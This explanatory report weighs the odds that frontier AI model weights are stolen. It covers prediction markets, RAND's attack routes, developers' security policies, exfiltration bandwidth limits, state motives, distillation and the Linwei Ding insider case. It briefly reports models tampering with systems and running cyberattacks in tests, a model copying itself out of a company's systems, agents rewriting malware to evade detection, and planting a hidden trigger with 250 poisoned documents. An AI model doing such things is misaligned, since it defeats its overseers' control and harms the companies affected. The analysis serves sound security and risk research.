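Small trades can easily move the 41% price. One automated trader commented that it had spent Ṁ78 on NO shares, which pushed the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The whole market had seen only about Ṁ1,800 of trading. By comparison, Manifold's more general question, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, had drawn 248 traders and Ṁ62,000, although those bets were spread over many separate predictions.

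That trader estimated the chance at 18%, which implies an expected profit of about Ṁ31 on its Ṁ78 bet. Few people will spend an afternoon researching AI security for that much play money, so the price can stay at 41% even when an informed trader would consider it far too high.

Thin trading matters most for questions that stay open a long time, like these. For Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus analysed 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading tended to be more accurate, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant for shorter ones. There weren't enough matching questions to compare these sites with Manifold or Metaculus.

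The same article describes weekly markets on Covid cases that Kalshi ran in 2021, which averaged only $8,000 in trading. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a given week, and they did. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, but the author counted several big misses among these markets and judged the trading too light for them to be credible.

The 50% for the Russian question is even less informative. Manifold questions normally open at 50%, and only three people had traded, for a total of Ṁ107, so the probability may never have moved far from there. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked* attracted only two traders.

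A distant deadline also discourages people from correcting a price. Someone who thinks the probability in the Russian question should be 10% can buy NO shares at 50% and expect an 80% profit. But they have to wait four years for it, so the return is about 16% a year, and they could earn a much higher annual return on a mispriced question that closes next week.

Play money isn't necessarily a serious problem. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post by someone at the company, defends Manifold with an analysis showing good calibration, meaning that about 30% of the events priced at 30% happen, and likewise at other prices. Metaculus also has a good record, according to the Asterisk article, whose author used to work at Metaculus. But these records cover thousands of questions, many with far more participants, so they are only limited reassurance about a market with three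 participants.

The post also describes traders who had inside information about a public statement on AI risk before it appeared. Employees who knew that their company was about to announce a theft could also trade on that knowledge, so even a small market might give some warning. A price jump shortly before an announcement would be more informative than months of drifting around 40%.

### A check on the 41%

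The market's history gives another reason to doubt the price. On 9 May 2026 the question had 236 days left, so a 41% chance was equivalent to about 56% a year. According to one of the automated traders, the market had already run for two and a half years without a documented weight theft from a major lab. At a steady 56% a year, the chance of going that long without an announcement was only about 13%. The other trader's estimate of 18% is equivalent to 26% a year, which gives a 46% chance of the same result.

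The risk may have risen sharply in 2026 as models became more valuable and better at hacking, in which case earlier years would be a poor guide. Even so, 41% looks high for an event that requires a company to notice a theft and admit to it within eight months. The price, which dates from May, is also long out of date. If no company had announced a theft by 5 December, the rate implied by that price would leave only about a 6% chance of an announcement before the new year.

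The automated traders' lower estimates deserve some weight. In January 2024, the Asterisk author's company entered its AI forecasters in a play-money market, where they outperformed most human traders even with the models of that time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports developers' more recent claims that their systems beat Kalshi and Polymarket, and its author believes them.

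But both Manifold accounts worked from public reports and made similar arguments, so their estimates aren't independent expert assessments of the companies' security. One relied on Dean's forecast, noting that the modelled theft happens in early 2027, after the question closes. Someone who accepted Dean's timing could therefore bet against an announcement before 2027 and still expect China to steal the weights a few months later.

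### Why low prices and high expert estimates can both be right

Three of the questions in the table, judging by their titles alone, are about theft or leaks and don't require an announcement or proof. In practice they have the same limitation as the others, because nobody can resolve a question based on an undiscovered theft. Forecasters who want a good score have to predict what will become known by the deadline, so none of these platforms offers a direct estimate of the chance of a secret theft.

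The experts discussed earlier were considering the theft itself, whether or not anyone ever found out. An expert could consistently put theft before 2030 at 60% and an announcement by one of four companies before 2027 at 5%.

The 7% forecast on Metaculus can't settle the disagreement either, because it covers one incident and requires confirmation within about six months of it. Fourteen forecasters thought such confirmation unlikely, which is compatible with almost any view of whether China will steal a model in 2028.

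The absence of a recognisable copy is also weak evidence that no theft has occurred. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand account of a security official at an AI lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The founders of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department, were puzzled that anyone expected thieves to reveal what they had stolen.

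A forecast can be right about one model and still give little warning of leaks elsewhere. In 2022, Metaculus users gave a median probability of 1% that the weights of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with researchers on request, would be leaked or hacked before 2023. Some users gave higher probabilities, which raised the average to 3.4%. The weights stayed private, so the low forecast did well, but another Meta model leaked two months after the deadline.

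## Whether developers' security would stop a determined attacker

Most people on both sides accept that the best intelligence agencies are very good at breaking into computer systems, but they disagree about whether an AI company could keep one out. No developer appears to have published the results of a full-scale test attack on its weights, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of expert ratings of possible attacks, the companies' own policies, a few outside reviews and the difficulty of moving terabytes of data unnoticed.

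### RAND's 38 routes

A 2024 RAND study lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve entering a building, tampering with a supplier's products, or bribing or blackmailing staff. The most extreme is a military takeover. RAND had evidence that attackers had already used most of the 38 against real systems.

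RAND then asked experts to rate how feasible each route was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND published the rough centre of their opinions instead of a strict average, and disregarded any opinion that a known attack had disproved.

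Eight routes scored 1 for every class of attacker up to OC3, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for states. A company that prepares only for OC3 attackers could therefore leave them unguarded without trouble until a state tried one. Up to 30 other routes give at least one of the weaker classes a chance against an average company.

The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would keep out every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The ratings are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers who matter most to a forecast of state theft.

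Each score is for a single operation, so the scores are also not yearly probabilities. They apply to a target with only SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. They apply only when an attacker is trying to steal weights, and don't measure how often anyone tries.

Read as forecasts, these scores could overstate or understate the chance of theft. A route with a high score may still carry a low chance of theft, because frontier developers have better security than the average company and a theft takes several successful steps. But an attacker can choose among many routes. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of blocking a particular attacker on each of the 38 routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 86%. Even at 99% per route, it is 32%.

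For this reason RAND recommends independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets past one still faces another. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through 4% of attacks and four let through 0.16%. But the layers are rarely fully independent. If there is a 2% chance that the attacker has recruited an administrator who can switch them all off, the chance of success stays above 2% however many layers the company adds.

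### What the later RAND report adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights and found 44 routes, six of them new. Those six mostly involve watching or listening to people who know the secrets, which is of little direct use for stealing terabytes of weights. They didn't produce new ratings for weights. Their scores also aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because their 20 experts gave yes-or-no answers that the researchers converted to a five-point scale.

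Its most useful finding for weight theft is that the experts considered several routes feasible even for unskilled attackers (OC1), including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software components. These routes depend on mistakes by the defender, and most of them are also on the 2024 list of routes to the weights, so a company with excellent technology could still lose its weights through carelessness.

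The report also treats a developer's own AI tools as a possible source of leaks. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material they aren't allowed to see. RAND's 2024 list included several attacks on AI software, but companies have since given AI systems much more access to their internal work.

### What the companies promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, recommends a minimum security level for each of five dangerous capabilities. Google added a level called SL2+ to RAND's scale. It combines SL2 with measures such as background checks and a security team on call at all hours, to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

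| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | A theft could be very damaging, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and society's adaptation make stricter security not worth the cost |
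| Change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Speed up AI development substantially | SL3 | A thief could reach more powerful models sooner, though much of the speed-up would come from the systems around the model |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful models |

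Google recommends security meant to stop state attackers only once a model can automate AI research. Its reasoning about weapons has a gap, because a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to people who would misuse them but couldn't have stolen them.

The recommendations aren't firm promises either. Google can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because competitors with similar models do no better. It also adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's list of measures. But Google writes that its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums.

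Google argues that its recommendations will have "limited social utility" unless the whole frontier field follows them. For example, suppose five companies have equally good models, each with an independent 10% chance of losing its weights over some period. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 41%. Making one company's weights completely safe lowers that chance only to 34%, while halving the risk at all five lowers it to 23%.

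The argument is weaker for a company whose model is clearly ahead of the others, because protecting that model denies thieves something they can't get elsewhere. Every company can also use the same argument to justify delaying investment in security. The argument also leaves out the tools and methods that a company may develop when it does invest, which its competitors can copy.

Anthropic also writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy separates these recommendations from what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. They include security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

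Anthropic's plan builds on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it promises to maintain or improve. In an earlier version of its policy, the standard for ASL-3 security was strong protection against non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

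That exclusion covers much of the employee theft that Nevo worried about. If "insider" includes staff at the cloud providers whose machines run the model, the standard also leaves out people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises.

Anthropic does have measures against ordinary insiders. In October 2024 it described plans to end standing access to the weights, require a second employee's approval for temporary access, and give researchers tools for working with a model without accessing its files. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. If these measures work as described, far fewer people could copy the weights than Dean's figure of 1,000 employees suggests, although a spy among them could still help an outside attacker.

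The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendations may soon matter. In February 2026 the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. The current plan for that stage includes ambitious research on security against the world's best-funded attackers. That research may eventually produce SL4 protection, but would not provide it at the start.

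The other large American developers have said less about which attackers they expect to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI required stronger security for more capable models but didn't tie these requirements to RAND's attacker classes. xAI, now part of SpaceX, aimed in 2025 to stop motivated non-state attackers. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical, which could mean almost any level of security.

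None of these policies promises to stop a leading intelligence agency today. That doesn't prove the companies would fail, since a company may do more than it promises and has good reason to keep its best defences secret.

### What outsiders have checked

The most detailed outside review of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

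These percentages measure written commitments across all kinds of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's 34% isn't an estimate of how many attacks it would stop. A company with a vague policy might have excellent security, and one with a detailed policy might have poor security. The review tells us more about how hard it would be to catch a company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to establish when the framework doesn't specify what the developer must do.

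An audit of the actual defences would be much better evidence, but no frontier developer appears to have published one that places its weight security on RAND's scale. Google says specialists test its infrastructure by trying to break in, but its framework doesn't report what they found. Anthropic aims to have outside experts review its regular risk reports, and those reviews could eventually provide a more independent view.

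Even a favourable audit would leave much uncertain about a company's security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with model theft among the risks to examine. They described the lowest level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, as the best of current practice. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

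Dean's and Ladish's estimates that developers were at SL2 or SL3 therefore remain informed guesses. No published audit shows whether any particular company has since reached SL4.

### How long the files take to copy

One defence doesn't depend on trusting the company's description of its staff and software. The weights are so large that a strict limit on outgoing data can turn a quick theft into a slow one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "size defense". The time a thief needs is

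days = size of the files ÷ outgoing data the thief can use per day

The table applies this to a ten-terabyte model, the size that Dean expected by April 2027.

| Outgoing data the thief can use | Full files | Files compressed to a quarter of their size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB a day | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 50 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days |
| 5 GB a day | 5.5 years | 500 days |

The thief may not be able to use a company's whole daily data limit. If the limit is 50 GB, legitimate traffic uses 90% of it, and the company would notice any traffic over the limit, the thief can take only 5 GB a day.

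The longer a theft takes, the more likely the company is to notice it. If its monitoring had a 1% chance of catching the thief each day, it would catch a ten-day theft about 10% of the time, a 50-day theft about 39% of the time and a 200-day theft about 87% of the time.

Compressing a model's weights makes them easier to steal because there is less data to copy. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and using 4 bits instead shrinks the files to a quarter of their size, usually with some loss of quality. A thief can tolerate a greater loss than a company with paying customers, and can partly repair it with further training. However, some developers already store their models in fewer than 16 bits per weight, so compressing them further would save less.

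Checking a model's answers can slow an attacker who hides stolen weights in them. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues tested a detection method that runs the model again to see whether it would plausibly have produced the server's answers. This leaves so little room to hide data that the theft in their example would take more than 200 days. If the attacker compressed the weights fourfold, it would take about 50 days.

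RAND's experts disagreed about limiting how much data a system can send out. Some considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different machines. A data centre used only for training has little reason to send out large amounts of data, so a strict limit would disrupt little. Machines that serve millions of customers have to send out a great deal of text, and a limit below that amount would shut the service down.

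RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data only from SL4 upwards, so a company at SL3 might not have them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included early limits on outgoing data, but it gave no figure to use in the calculation above. A limit also has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten sites hold the weights and each allows 50 GB out a day, a thief with access to all of them can copy a different part from each and finish in 20 days instead of 200.

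The large size of model weights is a good reason to doubt that a hacker could copy them in an afternoon, but only if the developer limits how fast data can leave its network, applies the limit to every copy, and has someone act on what monitoring detects. These measures don't stop someone from carrying the files out on a drive.

### AI on both sides

RAND's ratings and most of the expert estimates date from before AI models became good at hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model has since found thousands of zero-days. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* reported that Anthropic had two models more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which was newer than Mythos Preview.

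This probably matters most for the gap between criminals and states. An intelligence agency can afford to stockpile flaws that nobody else knows about, whereas a criminal group usually can't. If a model can find such flaws cheaply, OC3 attackers may be able to use some of the eight routes that RAND thought only states could use. RAND's scores were for feasibility in 2024, and it warned that some could change substantially.

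A developer's own models can also threaten the weights from inside the company. SC Media reported that Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful behaviour by its own models. Google wants its security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, but acknowledges that RAND didn't design its security levels for that purpose.

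Most of the evidence on the defenders' side concerns plans. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic intends to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This could help against insider threats, since human reviewers struggle to monitor insiders at scale. Google cites automated defence as a reason not to require more than SL2+ for models that are good at hacking. Neither company has published figures on how many intrusions these systems stop.

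Developers have a clear advantage because they can use their best models before anyone else. A company could find and fix flaws in its own software for months before attackers had a model of similar ability. But fixing most flaws may not be enough. Suppose a company's systems contain 20 serious flaws, and an attacker without AI has a 5% chance of finding each one, and so a 64% chance of finding at least one. The company then uses AI to fix 18 of them, but the attacker also gets better tools and now has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining two. The attacker's chance of finding at least one rises to 75%.

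The outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker's and the company's AI models find the same software flaws. If the attacker's model finds only flaws that the company's model has already found, the company can easily block the attack by fixing those flaws first. But software fixes don't stop a bribed employee, and attackers may target employees instead if hacking becomes harder.

Anthropic's decision to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks suggests that the company isn't satisfied with its current protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported for CNN the same day. These steps are some evidence that security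 isn't comfortably keeping up with AI's abilities, but they also concern misuse and the models' own behaviour, so they aren't an admission that the weights are easy to steal.

### What this means for each class of attacker

The evidence suggests that hobbyists and opportunistic hackers (OC1 and OC2) are unlikely to steal the weights. Experts largely agree on how to stop them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already take the basic measures for protecting insights at these levels. A theft would probably require a serious blunder by the developer, such as leaving a forgotten copy of the weights unprotected. Such blunders happen, but attackers who depend on them add only a little to the total probability of theft.

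OC3 needs separate estimates for outside criminals and insiders. Google and xAI both aim to stop well-funded criminals, and a limit on outgoing data would make a criminal group's work much slower. That justifies fairly low odds for outside criminals, though with less confidence than before AI made unknown flaws easier to find. There is much less evidence about insiders. Anthropic's security standard excludes the most dangerous insiders, and no company has published how many people could copy its weights or how often it catches someone trying, so forecasters have to estimate that risk largely from past cases.

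The chance that a standard state operation (OC4) would succeed is very uncertain from public evidence. No developer has shown that it is at SL4, and the two that discuss that level in most detail recommend it for future capabilities or for the industry as a whole. Estimates of 5% and 50% per operation are both compatible with what is known. Over five independent attempts, they imply a 23% and a 97% chance of at least one theft. So even someone who trusts the companies enough to choose 5% would have to expect few attempts to conclude that the overall chance of theft is low.

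Developers can't rely on their security to stop a top-priority state operation (OC5). RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to stop such operations, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer might get lucky or detect the operation in time, but a state willing to spend years and up to a billion dollars would have a good chance of success. So anyone who thinks such a state is unlikely to steal the weights has to believe it would rather spend the effort on something else.

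## Whether states able to steal weights want them enough to try

A state that could steal the weights still has to decide to try. For any one attacker and end date,

P(theft) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

An attempt here means a serious effort to copy the weights, however many operations it takes. If a state has a 30% chance of trying and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries, the probability that it steals the weights is 24%.

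States' ability to steal weights and their desire to try are linked, because agencies choose targets partly by how hard they are to break into. Better security therefore lowers both. Hackers may also break in for another reason and then find the weights within reach. Lohn (2026) pointed out in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that AI companies hold details of thousands of newly found software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Those flaws would attract hackers who had no interest in the models.

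### What a thief could do with the weights

Private hacking is the least demanding use of stolen weights. An intelligence agency could remove the model's safeguards and use it to hack other countries' software, which would take some engineers and enough chips to hold the model in memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the ten-terabyte model that Dean expected by April 2027 would need at least 125 of them, or about 32 if the thief compressed the files to a quarter of their size. China could easily find that many, and Russia probably could too.

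Using a stolen model for AI research takes many more resources. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines a company with an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole this model could speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the company, but it would need researchers and a large supply of chips for their experiments. China has both. Russia does very little AI research, so the same speedup would help it much less.

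A thief would probably learn less from studying the files. Banerjee expects them to reveal the model's architecture but little about how the company trained it. A thief might be able to extract secrets by questioning a model trained on the company's internal documents, although a commenter on the post doubted that this would work. A more practical use is to train another model on the stolen one's answers. The thief could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, including the reasoning that companies often hide from customers, without having its accounts banned.

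A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts there is much of a market while free models are only a few months behind. Selling access to the public would be even harder, because the thief would need a huge number of chips and the original developer could undercut the thief's prices.

The $100 million guess gives a rough check on whether theft is worth the cost. By RAND's definitions, a standard state operation (OC4) costs up to $10 million, so even the most expensive one would break even with a 10% chance of success. A top-priority operation (OC5) can cost up to $1 billion, and at that cost it would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. A state would pay that much only if it valued the model's military or research uses far above the sale price.

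Publishing stolen weights would take almost no resources, but it would expose the theft and let every rival use the model. China also has little need to publish a stolen model, because its companies already attract users worldwide with their own open models.

### What a state can get without stealing

Openly released models are the easiest substitute for stolen weights. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Other measurements give a longer lag, including a US government evaluation that put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

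Open models are a poorer substitute for frontier models in hacking than in ordinary work, and hacking is probably the use intelligence agencies care about most. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best public American models in tests of front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. By October, open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

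But a model half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

Distillation is the other main substitute. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies …* (September 2026) reports that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around American restrictions through resellers called "transfer stations" and spread their requests across many providers to avoid detection. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made training much faster and cheaper.

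According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so this took less than seven weeks. Few thefts of terabytes of weights would benefit the thief that quickly.

Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates that model's release to 29 September 2025. The general accusation is on firmer ground, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported distillation of their own models. (The agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records.)

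Distillation can copy only what a model outputs. Anthropic's safeguards block much of the harmful hacking that Fable could otherwise do, so a distiller can't easily collect examples of it. That could be one reason Kimi K3 is better at coding than at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap.

Spies can also use a model by opening an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. So some of the people best able to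 steal an American model were already getting useful work from one without having its weights, at least until Anthropic stopped them.

### What makes theft more attractive

These substitutes are much less useful when a company withholds its best model. Lohn argued that the only way for China to learn what Anthropic's Mythos could do was to steal it. That slightly overstates the case, since the forum users who got into Mythos in April did so without stealing it. But a developer can lock such users out, and an agency planning a long hacking campaign would want a copy it controlled.

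China may also catch up by itself. In June a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A Chinese model that good would remove most of the reason to steal Mythos, though China could still want to steal whatever American companies had built since.

Limits on chip exports can make a state more or less interested in stealing weights. A country short of chips struggles to train a frontier model, so it has more to gain from stealing one, but it can run fewer copies. China's own policy adds to its shortage. Lohn told the commission that the US had loosened its export controls in late 2025, but that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips by April 2026, apparently because it wanted to support its own chipmakers. Chinese companies had meanwhile smuggled in chips worth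 billions of dollars.

States' motive to steal weights could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier, but added, "the months are denser now". If research ran five times as fast, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as 30 months used to. A free model six months behind would then be a much worse substitute for a frontier model, and a state that had fallen behind might see theft as its only way to catch up.

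### Whether Russia could gain from one stolen model

Russia has skilled hackers but few advanced chips. *If you can't beat them, steal*, an article from KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, argues that this makes theft essential for Russia. Sanctions can keep chips out of the country, but Russian spies could download a stolen model. KCSI puts Russia's domestic chip production 13-fold behind China's and 33-fold behind America's, without explaining the measure. It compares the situation to the Cold War, when Soviet intelligence stole Western technology that the country couldn't buy.

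The hardware requirements support this argument, because a country that can't assemble the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a model may still be able to smuggle in the 125 needed to run one.

A state might not try because a stolen model soon loses its advantage over open models. If open models match its hacking ability six or seven months after its release, the advantage lasts about 200 days. A theft that starts on release day and takes 50 days leaves the thief 150 days to use it. At 50 gigabytes a day, copying a ten-terabyte model would take all 200 days.

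Russia also uses the substitutes heavily. KCSI describes a military hacking unit whose malware got its commands from Qwen, an open Chinese model. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Russian AI products rely on such models too, and that this makes Russia more dependent on China.

But half a year is a long time in a war. A software flaw that Russia found with a stolen model would stay useful until somebody fixed it, and documents stolen through that flaw could stay useful for years. The advantage would also last longer if Russia stole a model months before its release. Hackers who kept their access to the company could also take the next model, unless the company discovered the theft and tightened its security.

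The ageing argument is therefore a strong reason not to steal a released model to build products, but a weaker reason not to steal a withheld one for espionage. A better reason to doubt that Russia would try is that its hackers are busy. The group in Anthropic's report concentrated on Ukraine's government and drone makers, and spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system. One group's targets don't reveal the whole country's priorities, but frontier weights would compete for hackers' time with targets that help Russia in the war immediately.

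### How likely each attacker is to try

No public source counts attempts to steal frontier weights, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on motives and alternatives.

| Attacker | Main reason to steal | Main reason not to | Chance of a serious attempt before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Hacking and faster AI research | Distillation and strong models of its own | Well above one-half |
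| Russia | Hacking with a model it couldn't train | Open Chinese models; more urgent targets in Ukraine | Very uncertain, perhaps around one-half |
| Criminal groups | Ransom or resale | Easier money from customer data | Low for a planned campaign, higher for a chance opportunity |
| Rival companies | Avoiding the cost of training | Distillation, hiring and the risk of prosecution | Low |

Lohn called China's incentives "mixed", and they were weaker before models became good at hacking. He said American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China is trying to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible, which doesn't require the best American model. Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a stolen model. Lohn cited American research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger. That risk would worry a ministry that wanted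 to run its own systems on the model much more than a spy agency that wanted to use the model to attack someone else's systems.

China still seems likely to try, because only one part of the state needs to support an attempt. Distillation works for companies that want to sell products, but a security service can't use it to get a withheld model for hacking. If just 1% of the OC4 operations that RAND thinks a top cyber power can run were aimed at weights, China would make about one attempt a year.

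Criminals could profit from stolen weights without chips or AI researchers, by threatening to publish them unless the company paid. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, then put it on a public website to press for a ransom. That is as much data as a frontier model held in 2024, by Dean's estimate. But extortion groups usually scan for weak systems and target customer records. They might take weights they came across, but a months-long campaign against a well-defended AI company would be a poor use of their time.

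A rival company that stole weights would risk prosecution for something it can partly get by other means, and it can get a great deal from distillation alone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, in a campaign aimed at the model's reasoning. A Chinese company could also benefit from weights its government stole, but that theft would count as an attempt by the state.

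The lack of data on attempts matters less for China than for Russia. If China's chance of trying is between 60% and 95%, and it would succeed half the time, the probability of a Chinese theft is between 30% and 48%. If the chance of trying is instead fixed at 80% and the chance of success varies from 10% to 80%, the probability of theft ranges from 8% to 64%. People who disagree about how likely a Chinese theft is are therefore probably disagreeing about the companies' defences. For Russia, a 20% chance of trying and a 70% chance are both defensible, so the estimate depends much more on motive.

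## Insider cases, breaches and leaks at AI companies

Court records, company statements and news reports describe more than a dozen incidents relevant to how someone might steal frontier weights. No company or government has confirmed an exfiltration of frontier weights, but in at least two of the incidents, unpublished weights ended up online through people with lawful access. Although most of the others involved documents, source code, emails or the use of a model, they show how people got past companies' defences and how long it took anyone to notice.

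### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the original indictment from March 2024, in which prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He allegedly evaded Google's software for catching such transfers by pasting the files' contents into the notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

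That year a Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and he spent five months in China, where he joined its fundraising meetings. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, which planned to replicate Google's computing platform and adapt it to China's needs. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

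Google didn't find out about the copying until that month, as Jones reported for The Register. This was about 19 months after the first upload and seven months after the last. The public learned of it in March 2024, when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

Prosecutors first counted more than 500 stolen files, but by February 2025 the US Department of Justice had raised the figure to more than 1,000. A company that discovers a theft may therefore need a long time to work out what it has lost.

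The files Ding stole described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the stolen secrets, and model weights are not among them. Ding pasted the material into a notes application, which wouldn't have worked for model weights because they are too large. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. Even at a megabyte a page, that is about two gigabytes, or one five-hundredth of a one-terabyte model.

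In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. But according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft counts stood. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider can take secrets from a frontier developer, but not that a state has recruited one.

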